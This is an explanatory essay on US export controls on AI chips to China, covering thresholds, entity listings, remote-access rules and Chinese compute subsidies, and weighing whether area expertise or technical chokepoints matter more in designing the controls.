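# Cultural and area expertise in the design of AI export-control policy

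## How chip export controls work and what area expertise means

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips. China is the main target country, meaning the one whose access to the technology the controls are meant to limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules.

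Area expertise is trained knowledge of one country's language, institutions, politics and society, usually including time spent there. Chip controls grew out of the skills of engineers, who can say how fast a chip is, and trade lawyers, who can turn that into a regulation. People who work on the controls disagree about whether the drafters also need to know China. Some say they don't, because a factory without the right machine cannot make the chip, whatever its managers or ministers think. Others say they do, because the people subject to a rule can respond by restructuring a company, renting a product they may not buy, or deciding they no longer want it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a control consists of.

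### The parts of a control

Export controls usually start from an item. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each restricted type of product a code and a technical description. For AI chips, the description is based on total processing performance (TPP). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (the multiply-then-add step that makes up most of an AI calculation), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP, counted in trillions, is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000. Regulators like this kind of measure because they can calculate it from the manufacturer's data sheet without knowing who will use the chip or why.

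A chip above the threshold can still be sold, but the seller needs a licence, and the chance of getting one depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to that product and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials deny the application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The review policy can matter more than the threshold. When BIS opened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, its final rule in the Federal Register (2026) left the chip on the control list and changed the review policy, only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

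Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List, maintained by BIS, names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US items without a licence. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura among the Chinese firms on the list. For most of the list's history, the restrictions applied only to the named organisation and its branches, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with the Affiliates Rule. According to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025), the rule extends the restrictions to any firm that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations, and an exporter who cannot establish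 a firm's ownership must apply for a licence.

The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it in November 2025, which reopened the subsidiary gap. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) ties this to the US-China trade truce, in which Washington paused the rule and Beijing paused its limits on rare-earth exports.

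BIS can also restrict how a buyer uses a product and what help Americans give. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for otherwise unrestricted goods if they know the goods will be used to make advanced chips in China. American citizens and firms have also needed one to support such production, even when no American product is involved. CSIS points out that BIS had previously used both kinds of control only for weapons of mass destruction, and that extending them to chip factories was a new legal judgement.

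The last part of the controls is their reach over foreign-made goods, without which the rest would achieve little, because much of the supply chain lies outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines are a chokepoint, a product or tool that few firms can make, so that controlling it limits everyone who depends on it. BIS extends its authority abroad through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which places an item made in a foreign factory under US law if American technology or software was used to make it or the equipment that made it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this reach for chipmaking tools, so that one US-origin chip inside a machine can be enough. Since nearly every chip factory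 uses some American equipment, CSIS concludes that all the chips on earth now in effect count as American under the rule. Allied governments mostly have no comparable rule and no Entity List of the same breadth, so Washington still has to persuade them.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS first combined these parts into an AI policy on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the rules as a cascade that cut off advanced chips, then the software and machinery for making them, then the components China might use to build that machinery itself. The rules covered a chip only if it exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia promptly designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept most of the processing power of its best chips but exchanged data at 400 and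 300 gigabytes a second.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. It extended the controls to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 and added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by chip area, to cover small but efficient chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also lists 13 new names on the Entity List and licence requirements for 43 countries through which chips might reach China. BIS stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim was to keep China from technology that would modernise its armed forces. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

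In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which never came into use. It sorted the world into three groups: close partners with almost unrestricted access to chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia with no access, and a middle tier, including India, Israel and Poland, with national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the rationing systems of the First World War. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it left unclear which parts of the older guidance survived.

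The US government changed its judgement of Nvidia's H20 chip twice in 2025, though the chip itself stayed the same. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be slow enough to fall below the October 2023 limits. In April the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales there. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

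The government's share went up with the H200, a much stronger chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the January 2026 rule set the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that American orders will not be delayed, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the deal as approval in exchange for a 25 per cent cut of the revenue, but the rule contains no such clause. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) instead reports a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way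 to China.

By then the larger gap in the controls was remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had encouraged the practice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export rules, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS's new interim final rule, written by officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council, took effect on 19 November 2026 and reverses that position. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

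BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three changes to the controls. Chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, which the National Law Review converts to 758 H100 or H200 chips, or 334 of the newer B200. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, have fewer ways to show that a chip for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls. The document also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

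Under the data-centre control, a chip seller must now obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. The control exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what an online shopper or social-media user sees next, on the ground that they pose a lesser threat. It does not cover data centres inside the United States. BIS also now makes the contentious claim that its 2023 rule already forbade much of this renting, which surprised the lawyers who had been advising on the rule.

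Enforcement and legislation have moved quickly since. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to members of Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to one member present. The Business Times lists several bills now before Congress, including one that would let legislators block chip licences for countries such as China and another that would require location tracking in advanced processors.

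### The Chinese bodies behind "Beijing"

American accounts of these events tend to speak of "Beijing" as the other party. Four bodies recur under that name, and their jobs differ.

China's Commerce Ministry handles foreign trade and runs the country's export controls, which increasingly resemble the American ones. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that add to the country's economic-security powers, and notes that a regulation of October 2024 created an equivalent of the Entity List. China can also put foreign firms on a separate "unreliable entity list". Both lists work through licences, as the American system does. In April 2025 the ministry barred exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry has suspended the ban for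 a further two months from 10 November 2026, and that exporters may apply to it for permission. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes the same two-month pause for measures that barred 11 firms from trading with China or making new investments there. The period matches the latest US suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content, data and network security, and answers to a Communist Party commission as well as to the state. It has no general authority over trade, yet it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and reviews large investment projects, including chip factories and data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises manufacturing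 and telecommunications, writes plans and technical standards for the electronics industry, and does much of the day-to-day work of self-reliance, the Chinese policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products.

Officials in the same country can have conflicting interests. Those who want data centres running soon have a reason to let companies buy the best foreign chips, while those responsible for domestic chipmakers have a reason to stop them. An analyst who treats the country as a single decision-maker, ignoring its competing ministries, cities and firms, is making what foreign policy scholars call the unitary-actor assumption.

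### Three kinds of area expertise

People who call for "more China expertise" in export control may mean the ability to read Chinese, a working knowledge of Chinese institutions, or an understanding of how Chinese officials and managers see their own situation. A person can have one without the others. A fluent translator may not know how a ministry issues permits, and a lawyer who knows the permit system well may still misjudge what the officials who run it fear.

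Knowing Chinese helps most directly with working out who owns a company. Both the Affiliates Rule and the November 2026 rule depend on tracing a company to its parent, and for a Chinese parent that means reading registration records, shareholder filings and company notices in Chinese. Names can also cause confusion, since CSIS lists two firms with ties to Huawei under two names each, PXW or PengChip and PXT or Pensun, and each pair renders one Chinese name in Latin letters. PXW went on the Entity List early, but PXT and others such as SwaySure operated with few or no restrictions, ostensibly as independent companies, until BIS listed them in December 2024. CSIS blames opaque corporate structures. Knowing Chinese would not have made those structures transparent, but it was probably necessary to begin untangling them.

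Knowledge of Chinese institutions could help in designing the exemption for recommender systems. The Chinese companies that run the largest shopping and video platforms also train large AI models, so an exporter needs some way to tell whether a rented chip is being used for recommendations or for training those models. Since 2022, the Cyberspace Administration has required many providers of recommendation algorithms to file descriptions of them, and it publishes lists of the filings. Someone who knew this could ask a customer for its filing, and would also know that it describes what the algorithm does but not the chips it runs on. A drafter who knew of the registry might have written it into the rule as one piece of evidence among several, instead of having to rely on the customer's word or invent a new test.

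The third kind, knowledge of how officials and firms see things, is the hardest to define and probably the hardest to test. The H200 licences show where it could matter. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out Huang's reasoning, which parts of the administration share, that sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology while bans push Chinese rivals to improve. This strategy works only if China accepts the dependence. The January rule guards against China buying too many chips by capping volume and protecting American orders, but none of its conditions addresses the possibility that the Chinese government would limit purchases itself. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that Beijing had restricted some H200 sales, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when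 Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the latest quarter, so Beijing's restriction was far from total. Nvidia has given no public reason for the halt. Foreseeing official reluctance also did not require a China specialist. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and had his own reasons to oppose the sales, wrote in January that the Chinese were determined to develop their own chip industry regardless and could not be made "addicted" to American chips.

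Several of the best-known failures of the controls had little to do with China as such. An American company designed the H800 around an American threshold, and a better engineer at BIS might have anticipated this. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which the rules should have prevented. SMIC made the processor on older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, a technique that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already used. Chip engineering was enough to know that this was possible, but knowing that SMIC would accept the cost, and who would pay it, comes closer to area expertise. In practice the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate after the event.

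The argument over area expertise therefore divides into three questions. The first is whether export controls need such expertise, or whether firm enough control of a few chokepoints makes it unnecessary. The answer may depend on whether the task is writing a threshold, tracing a shell company or predicting what the Commerce Ministry will do next.

The second question is whether the national outlook of the people who write and advise on the rules distorts the rules. The usual charge is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a foreign government reasons and values things as one's own would. If the charge is right, long study of China might correct the error, or it might only replace one bias with another.

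The third question concerns remedies. Universities, foundations and parts of the AI-safety community propose to train and employ more specialists, assuming that the problem is a lack of knowledge. The H20 reversals give some reason to doubt this, since the government changed its mind twice within months about a chip whose properties it knew. Better-informed officials would help only if decision-makers listened to them.

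## The case that controls need knowledge of the target country

Each advanced chip that an export control stops is computing power that a Chinese firm does not get, and the simplest way to judge a control is to add up those losses. People who want area expertise in export control accept the sum but think it stops too early, because the firm then does something else. It may buy a Chinese chip, rent an American one abroad or rewrite its software to manage with less, and a ministry or city government may pay part of the bill. On this view,

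net effect = D − R,

where D is the capability that the control denies and R is the capability that the target gains by responding to it. An engineer can estimate D from data sheets and sales figures. Estimating R takes knowledge of who subsidises whom in the target country, which officials gain from doing so, and what a firm risks by refusing.

R counts only what the target would not have built anyway. Suppose a rule denies Chinese firms 100 units of computing power over five years, and Chinese chipmakers supply 70 units over that time. If they would have supplied 50 without the rule, R is 20 and the rule leaves China 80 units worse off. If they would have supplied only 10, R is 60 and the loss falls to 40. An outsider sees the same figures in both cases and can tell them apart only by judging what Chinese officials and firms would have done without the rule. Denial also starts when the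 rule takes effect, while a new factory or toolmaker takes years to mature and then stays, so a control can look successful for some time before the response catches up.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged governments and companies to study the ministries and policy cycles behind China's AI regulation. Charles Sun, a China policy analyst at the Yale School of Management who spent a decade in Beijing's financial sector, applies the same advice to chips in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026). He argues that American controls act on the supply of hardware, while Chinese firms are guided by domestic rewards and penalties. Because shortages make those rewards more valuable, he argues, tighter controls strengthen the system they are meant to weaken.

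### Registration and compute vouchers

Rules that China's Cyberspace Administration and six other ministries issued in 2023 require firms to register any generative AI service they offer to the Chinese public. Sun describes an application that includes a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages. The firm has to document where its training data came from, test the model against 31 listed risks in five categories, and explain what happens when the model produces forbidden content. If a firm skips the process, regulators can fine it, suspend its service, or have the service removed from app stores. By the end of 2025, they had registered 748 services, and another 435 applications built on registered models had completed a separate filing.

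China has long licensed films, games and publications by reviewing the finished work, but its AI rules also cover training data. Sun concludes that American proposals to punish individual Chinese AI firms wrongly treat them as independent actors, since every firm in the market has already accepted the state's standards. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because a company may accept content rules to reach Chinese customers and still prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Registration shows that the state has leverage over a firm, but not how the state uses that leverage on hardware.

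The rewards include compute vouchers, with which local governments refund part of what a firm spends on renting computing power. Shenzhen issued its first batch in March 2025, worth nearly 200 million yuan, to about 40 firms. Hangzhou budgets 250 million yuan a year. Sun focuses on how some cities vary the refund with the origin of the chip. He reports that the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on domestic chips and 30 per cent on others. A firm that spends 20 million yuan there, about $3 million, would get back 8 million yuan if it used Chinese chips and 6 million if it used foreign ones. The 2 million yuan difference gives the firm a reason to choose Huawei without being ordered to.

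Yizhuang pays no firm more than 20 million yuan a year. If that cap applies to both rates, a firm on the 40 per cent rate for domestic chips reaches it at 50 million yuan of spending, and a firm on the 30 per cent rate reaches it at about 67 million. The advantage of choosing domestic chips therefore peaks at 5 million yuan and disappears once spending reaches about 67 million. The zone's whole voucher budget is 100 million yuan a year, enough for five firms at the cap. Vouchers of this kind could influence a start-up's choice of chips, but are unlikely to influence a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions.

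The zone's own documents also contradict the 40 per cent figure. Beijing E-Town's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), the official guide to vouchers for the first half of 2026 (E-Town is Yizhuang's English name), sets a single ceiling of 30 per cent for all chips, so the firm in the example gets at most 6 million yuan. A new package in August kept the same rate and cap for companies working to run AI models more efficiently, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026).

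Yizhuang does favour Chinese chips, but through a different scheme. Beijing E-Town's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* (2025) offers cloud companies up to 10 per cent of the price of servers with domestic AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan. Sun's 40 per cent may be the sum of the two programmes' rates. If so, it combines payments to different companies, and the firm that rents the computing power benefits from the server subsidy only if the cloud company lowers its prices.

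Elsewhere the preference for domestic computing power is more direct. Sun gives Hangzhou's rates as 30 per cent for domestic and 20 per cent for the rest. A February 2025 draft from Zhongguancun Science City, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, offered model developers in another part of Beijing up to 50 per cent for using domestic computing power, which would return up to 10 million yuan on the same 20 million.

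Under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), the city-wide scheme refunds 10 to 50 per cent depending on the type of project, regardless of the chip's origin. But the bureau will not subsidise equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. A single warning from national authorities could therefore remove an American chip from the scheme, and the Cyberspace Administration had already alleged in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 posed security risks. A drafter in Washington who looked only at refund rates would miss this exclusion.

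Registration and subsidies are connected in some programs, as Sun maintains, but his claim that every voucher recipient has passed through registration is too broad. The city bureau asks applicants for proof that they have registered or filed their models. Yizhuang issues "model vouchers" that repay up to half the cost of using an AI model, and Beijing E-Town's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) restricts them to models registered with the Cyberspace Administration. The published guide lists no such condition for the zone's compute vouchers.

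Cheaper electricity probably matters more to the largest firms. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that local governments have cut power bills by up to half for some of the biggest data centres that use domestic chips. The discount compensates for the extra energy Chinese chips use to do the same work. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the subsidies as part of a systematic instruction to "use domestic". Its *Domestic substitution in AI chips* reports that domestic chips were neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones at the time.

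### How scarcity could strengthen the state's hand

Sun joins these pieces into a loop with four steps:

1. The United States restricts the supply of advanced chips to China.
2. Chinese firms rely more on domestic computing power, which subsidies make cheaper and government-backed programmes help to allocate.
3. Firms that rely on such programmes have more reason to anticipate what the state wants. The cheapest choice and the politically preferred one are now the same.
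4. To reach the performance that earns further support, firms use every route available. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often an American one.

American officials respond to distillation by calling for tighter controls, which starts the loop again. The loop can continue without an order from any Chinese official. American law cannot interrupt it in the middle, because BIS can license a chip and the president can freeze a company's assets, but neither has authority over a voucher that a Chinese city issues to a Chinese firm.

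The second step has the weakest support. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the Asia Society by four China specialists on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. People in the industry put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. The firms best placed to distil American models were thus the ones least dependent on subsidised Chinese computing power. Graylin also found that Chinese businesses and consumers pay little for text-based AI, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from other countries, whereas Sun assumes that they depend on state procurement.

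Other details from the same conference support his argument. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Central and local governments are both asking start-ups for shares, and firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Some training has already moved to Chinese hardware. For example, a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was trained on Huawei chips.

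BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access should be a better test of whether the loop exists, because it targets the rented foreign chips that have kept the leading developers outside it. Paul Triolo, who also attended the conference, expected Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, to keep its main training runs on Nvidia hardware until Huawei's new 8,192-chip system proved reliable or the risk of losing Nvidia supply became unacceptable. If the loop exists, the rule should push companies like Moonshot towards Huawei and state money. The loop is weaker than Sun believes if they instead find other foreign hosts or fall behind.

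Sun also cites a case in which the Chinese state used coercion. Manus, an AI company founded in China, built its product on American models, sold subscriptions worldwide and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion that December. Chinese authorities barred the co-founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to withdraw the deal. Sun sees this as a warning to other firms that leaving is dangerous. The warning may be milder than it looks, because Graylin and colleagues cite a report that Tencent is buying Manus for more than Meta offered.

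Sun says the loop continues only while domestic computing power is good enough to train competitive models. If the state's chips cannot support this training, a firm that depends on them will fail despite its loyalty. He judges that China's computing power is still good enough. He cites Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, who accepts that China can still train strong individual models because each training run takes only a fraction of the country's total capacity.

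An advocate of strict controls could accept the whole loop but argue that, if inadequate hardware breaks it, governments should make the hardware inadequate by tightening restrictions on chipmaking tools and on the memory that AI chips need. Sun's argument is therefore strongest against moderate controls, which make foreign chips scarce enough to push firms towards the state but leave domestic substitutes good enough to keep them there. Finding the threshold between moderate and strict controls takes engineering knowledge as well as knowledge of China. Tom's Hardware's *China provides computing vouchers for AI startups to train large language models* quotes an analyst at the research group 86Research who made a related point when vouchers were new, that they lower the cost of computing power but do nothing about its scarcity.

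Sun concedes more than his main claim suggests. He credits the controls with raising Chinese costs, slowing some transfers of capability and preserving part of the American and allied lead. He grants that American prosecutions of chip smugglers deter others. He leaves open whether subsidies contribute much to distillation, since American models are easy to reach through their public interfaces. He thinks relaxing the controls would not end the loop, because Chinese firms would get better hardware and keep the same subsidies. He suggests attracting AI researchers to the United States, setting conditions on market access for Chinese AI products, and putting American AI to use faster. BIS controls none of these. An official there who understood the argument could forecast a rule's side effects, but would need other agencies to act on most of the alternatives.

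### Whether the rules aim at the right target

Another argument for area expertise concerns what China wants from AI. American chip rules focus on the hardware for training the most capable models. If Beijing cares more about using adequate models in factories, hospitals and offices, the rules may restrict something that matters less to it than American officials assume.

Hao Chen of Harvard's Kennedy School and Meg Rithmire of its business school make this argument in a working paper on China's "diffusion-forward" strategy, which focuses on spreading the technology through the economy. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises their view that China treats AI as an input into production. The government's AI Plus programme aims for 70 per cent adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to CNAS's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*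 (2026). This matters for controls because, according to Triolo in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Chinese firms can get good enough results for such purposes from larger numbers of weaker chips that fall below the American thresholds.

The specialists at the Shanghai conference heard Chinese developers define artificial general intelligence, the goal of several American laboratories, as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one aim among several. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, writes in Graylin and colleagues that Xi Jinping, by emphasizing the sharing of AI, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier decides anything. Ran Guo spent ten days at industry events and found that medical AI companies were struggling with the question of who would pay. Public health insurance will not reimburse AI as a separate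 item, so a company has to prove that its product saves the insurer money overall, or sell it inside a device that the insurer already covers. Hospitals and firms are also slow to share data. An American chip rule changes none of this, and an analyst who knew only chips would not learn from the rule how fast Chinese hospitals were adopting AI.

The argument weakens if it claims that Beijing does not care about frontier AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes a dual-track strategy that develops frontier models and spreads AI at the same time. Chen also rejects the idea that these goals are opposed. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he calls frontier breakthroughs arguably the most important upstream factor and says that American policy has slowed China's leading developers. But he argues that a better model does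 not spread through an economy by itself, because it also needs suppliers, local officials, investors and manufacturers willing to try it.

Spreading AI also takes computing power. Each query to a model or inspection by a factory camera requires computation, known as inference, and 90 per cent adoption would require an enormous amount of it. Graylin and colleagues report that linking thousands of weaker chips, as Huawei does, speeds up training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer. Triolo notes that American officials restricted the H20 in April 2025 after realising it was ideal for inference. Controls on inference chips can therefore make diffusion more expensive, but they do not affect the obstacles Guo describes.

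China may also be worse at diffusion than its targets imply. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate that China was far from a technological superpower by this measure, and an essay in China Leadership Monitor pointed to a shortage of skilled AI workers and to China's slow adoption of earlier information technologies. Those assessments predate AI Plus. A more recent obstacle is the government's concern for jobs. CNAS recounts a 2025 case in which a Chinese court ruled that automating a job did not entitle a company to dismiss the worker, and that the company first had to try renegotiation, retraining or a transfer. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* predicts that AI Plus will expose competing priorities within the bureaucracy.

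Whether frontier-chip rules miss their target depends on their purpose. BIS's stated purpose in 2023 was to keep advanced technology from China's armed forces. If the aim is to deny the military computing power for weapons design, a ministry's plans for steel mills and hospitals are irrelevant. But those plans matter a great deal if the aim is to win an economic contest, which is how American officials and commentators often defend the same rules.

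### How much of the self-reliance drive did the controls cause?

All of these arguments assume that R is large, and the strongest objection is that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Its first national chip fund dates from 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. *Why have US chip export controls failed?*, from the Polish defence news site Defence24, puts that fund at $22 billion, the 2019 fund at $29 billion and the 2024 fund at $47.5 billion. It also gives an estimate of $142 billion for all Chinese state support to the industry between 2014 and 2023. Only the last 15 months of that period came after the October 2022 rules.

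The sizes of the three funds allow a crude estimate of how much the controls added. The second fund was 32 per cent larger than the first. Had the third grown at the same rate, it would have come to about $38 billion, so roughly $9 billion, or a fifth of the actual sum, was above trend. This estimate is weak because it rests on only three data points, and American policy influenced the trend itself. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American components. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", as Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues, and a debate followed over which parts of the chip supply chain China had to bring home. The second fund came after this, in 2019. So the controls on AI chips may have added little to state funding, while American restrictions since 2018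 added more.

A chip industry needs customers as well as state money, and the case against the controls is stronger on customers. Chen says that domestic suppliers had less than 10 per cent of China's market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 per cent three years later. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had not given up Nvidia despite eight years of state funding. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro (2026) attributes the change to uncertainty, arguing that a company will not build a billion-dollar business on a product that the next American regulation may forbid. Castro is president of a Washington think tank whose funders include corporations, and he too concedes that the controls delayed projects and forced Chinese firms to accept weaker technology.

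Triolo describes a similar change among chip factories. Chinese factories that could buy American machines had little reason to try unproven ones from local toolmakers. Once the October 2022 rules cut them off, they had to, and the toolmakers used the factories' production lines to find and fix faults in their machines. He thinks the effect was strongest in memory chips, which need less advanced lithography, and that the toolmakers can apply what they learned there to processors. A China specialist might have foreseen the subsidies, but foreseeing this effect would have taken someone who knew how Chinese factories chose their suppliers. Triolo adds that the rule withdrawing American staff from those factories left American companies knowing less about what was happening inside.

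The rise from 10 to 50 per cent still overstates the response, because part of it comes from the loss of foreign chips. Suppose Chinese firms buy 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones a year. If controls cut the foreign chips to 10 and domestic makers sell as many as before, the domestic share rises to 50 per cent although the country has 80 fewer chips. Output figures would separate the two effects better than market share does. Huawei and its rivals have clearly increased production as well, but market share does not measure how much of that increase the controls caused.

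Other industries offer a rough comparison. China built dominant positions in solar panels, batteries and electric cars through the same mix of state investment and competition among cities, without an American campaign to deny it the technology. Sun dates the tools in his argument, such as market-entry permits and unequal subsidies, to the early 2000s. The cities' motives do not depend on Washington, since their leaders advance by creating jobs, tax revenue and innovation, according to Graylin and colleagues. This history suggests that a Chinese AI-chip industry would exist today even without the controls. But chips are harder to make than solar panels, and Chinese buyers would have had a good foreign supplier, so the industry would probably be smaller and have fewer customers.

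The specialists who think the controls backfired rarely estimate how much smaller China's chip industry would have been without them. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, in testimony that Sun quotes, that the controls had prompted an accelerated, "whole-of-nation" effort to build a domestic supply chain. That is a weaker claim than saying the controls caused the effort. Defence24 blames the controls for provoking China but allows that its AI industry would likely have developed anyway. Triolo complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules, so it recorded no official forecast of Chinese chip production without them.

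If American restrictions were the main cause of China's push for self-reliance, relaxing them should bring some customers back. Washington relaxed them for the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips. This is consistent both with the view that self-reliance was always the plan and with the view that the controls created a commitment China will not now give up.

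## The case that technical chokepoints matter more

Supporters of hardware controls can agree that China will subsidise its chipmakers and look for ways around the rules, and still expect it to lack the machines it needs. They expect R in the sum D − R to stay small for years, because a few products in the supply chain have only one or two makers and more money would not quickly produce a substitute. If they are right, a drafter needs to know who makes each machine, who repairs it and what a factory can still do without it, and can largely ignore the buyer's politics.

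### Why some controls bind and others do not

The standard example of a technical chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML supplies. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of these machines to SMIC. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, bought many more, and probably become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. That is a guess about years of purchases that never happened, but the experience of two Chinese companies comes closer to a test.

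BIS put the memory maker YMTC on the Entity List in 2022. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), YMTC was badly hurt, turned to Chinese toolmakers, and by early 2026 held 13 per cent of the world market for NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. The processor maker SMIC cannot go beyond the 7-nanometre generation without a large rise in defective chips, while TSMC and Samsung are moving to 2 nanometres. Both Chinese companies benefit from the same policy of self-reliance, but they need different machines. YMTC's memory depends mainly on etching and deposition machines, which Chinese firms can supply, while SMIC's processors depend on lithography machines, which they cannot. A chip engineer would have had reason to predict different outcomes for the two companies, while an expert on Chinese politics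 would have had little.

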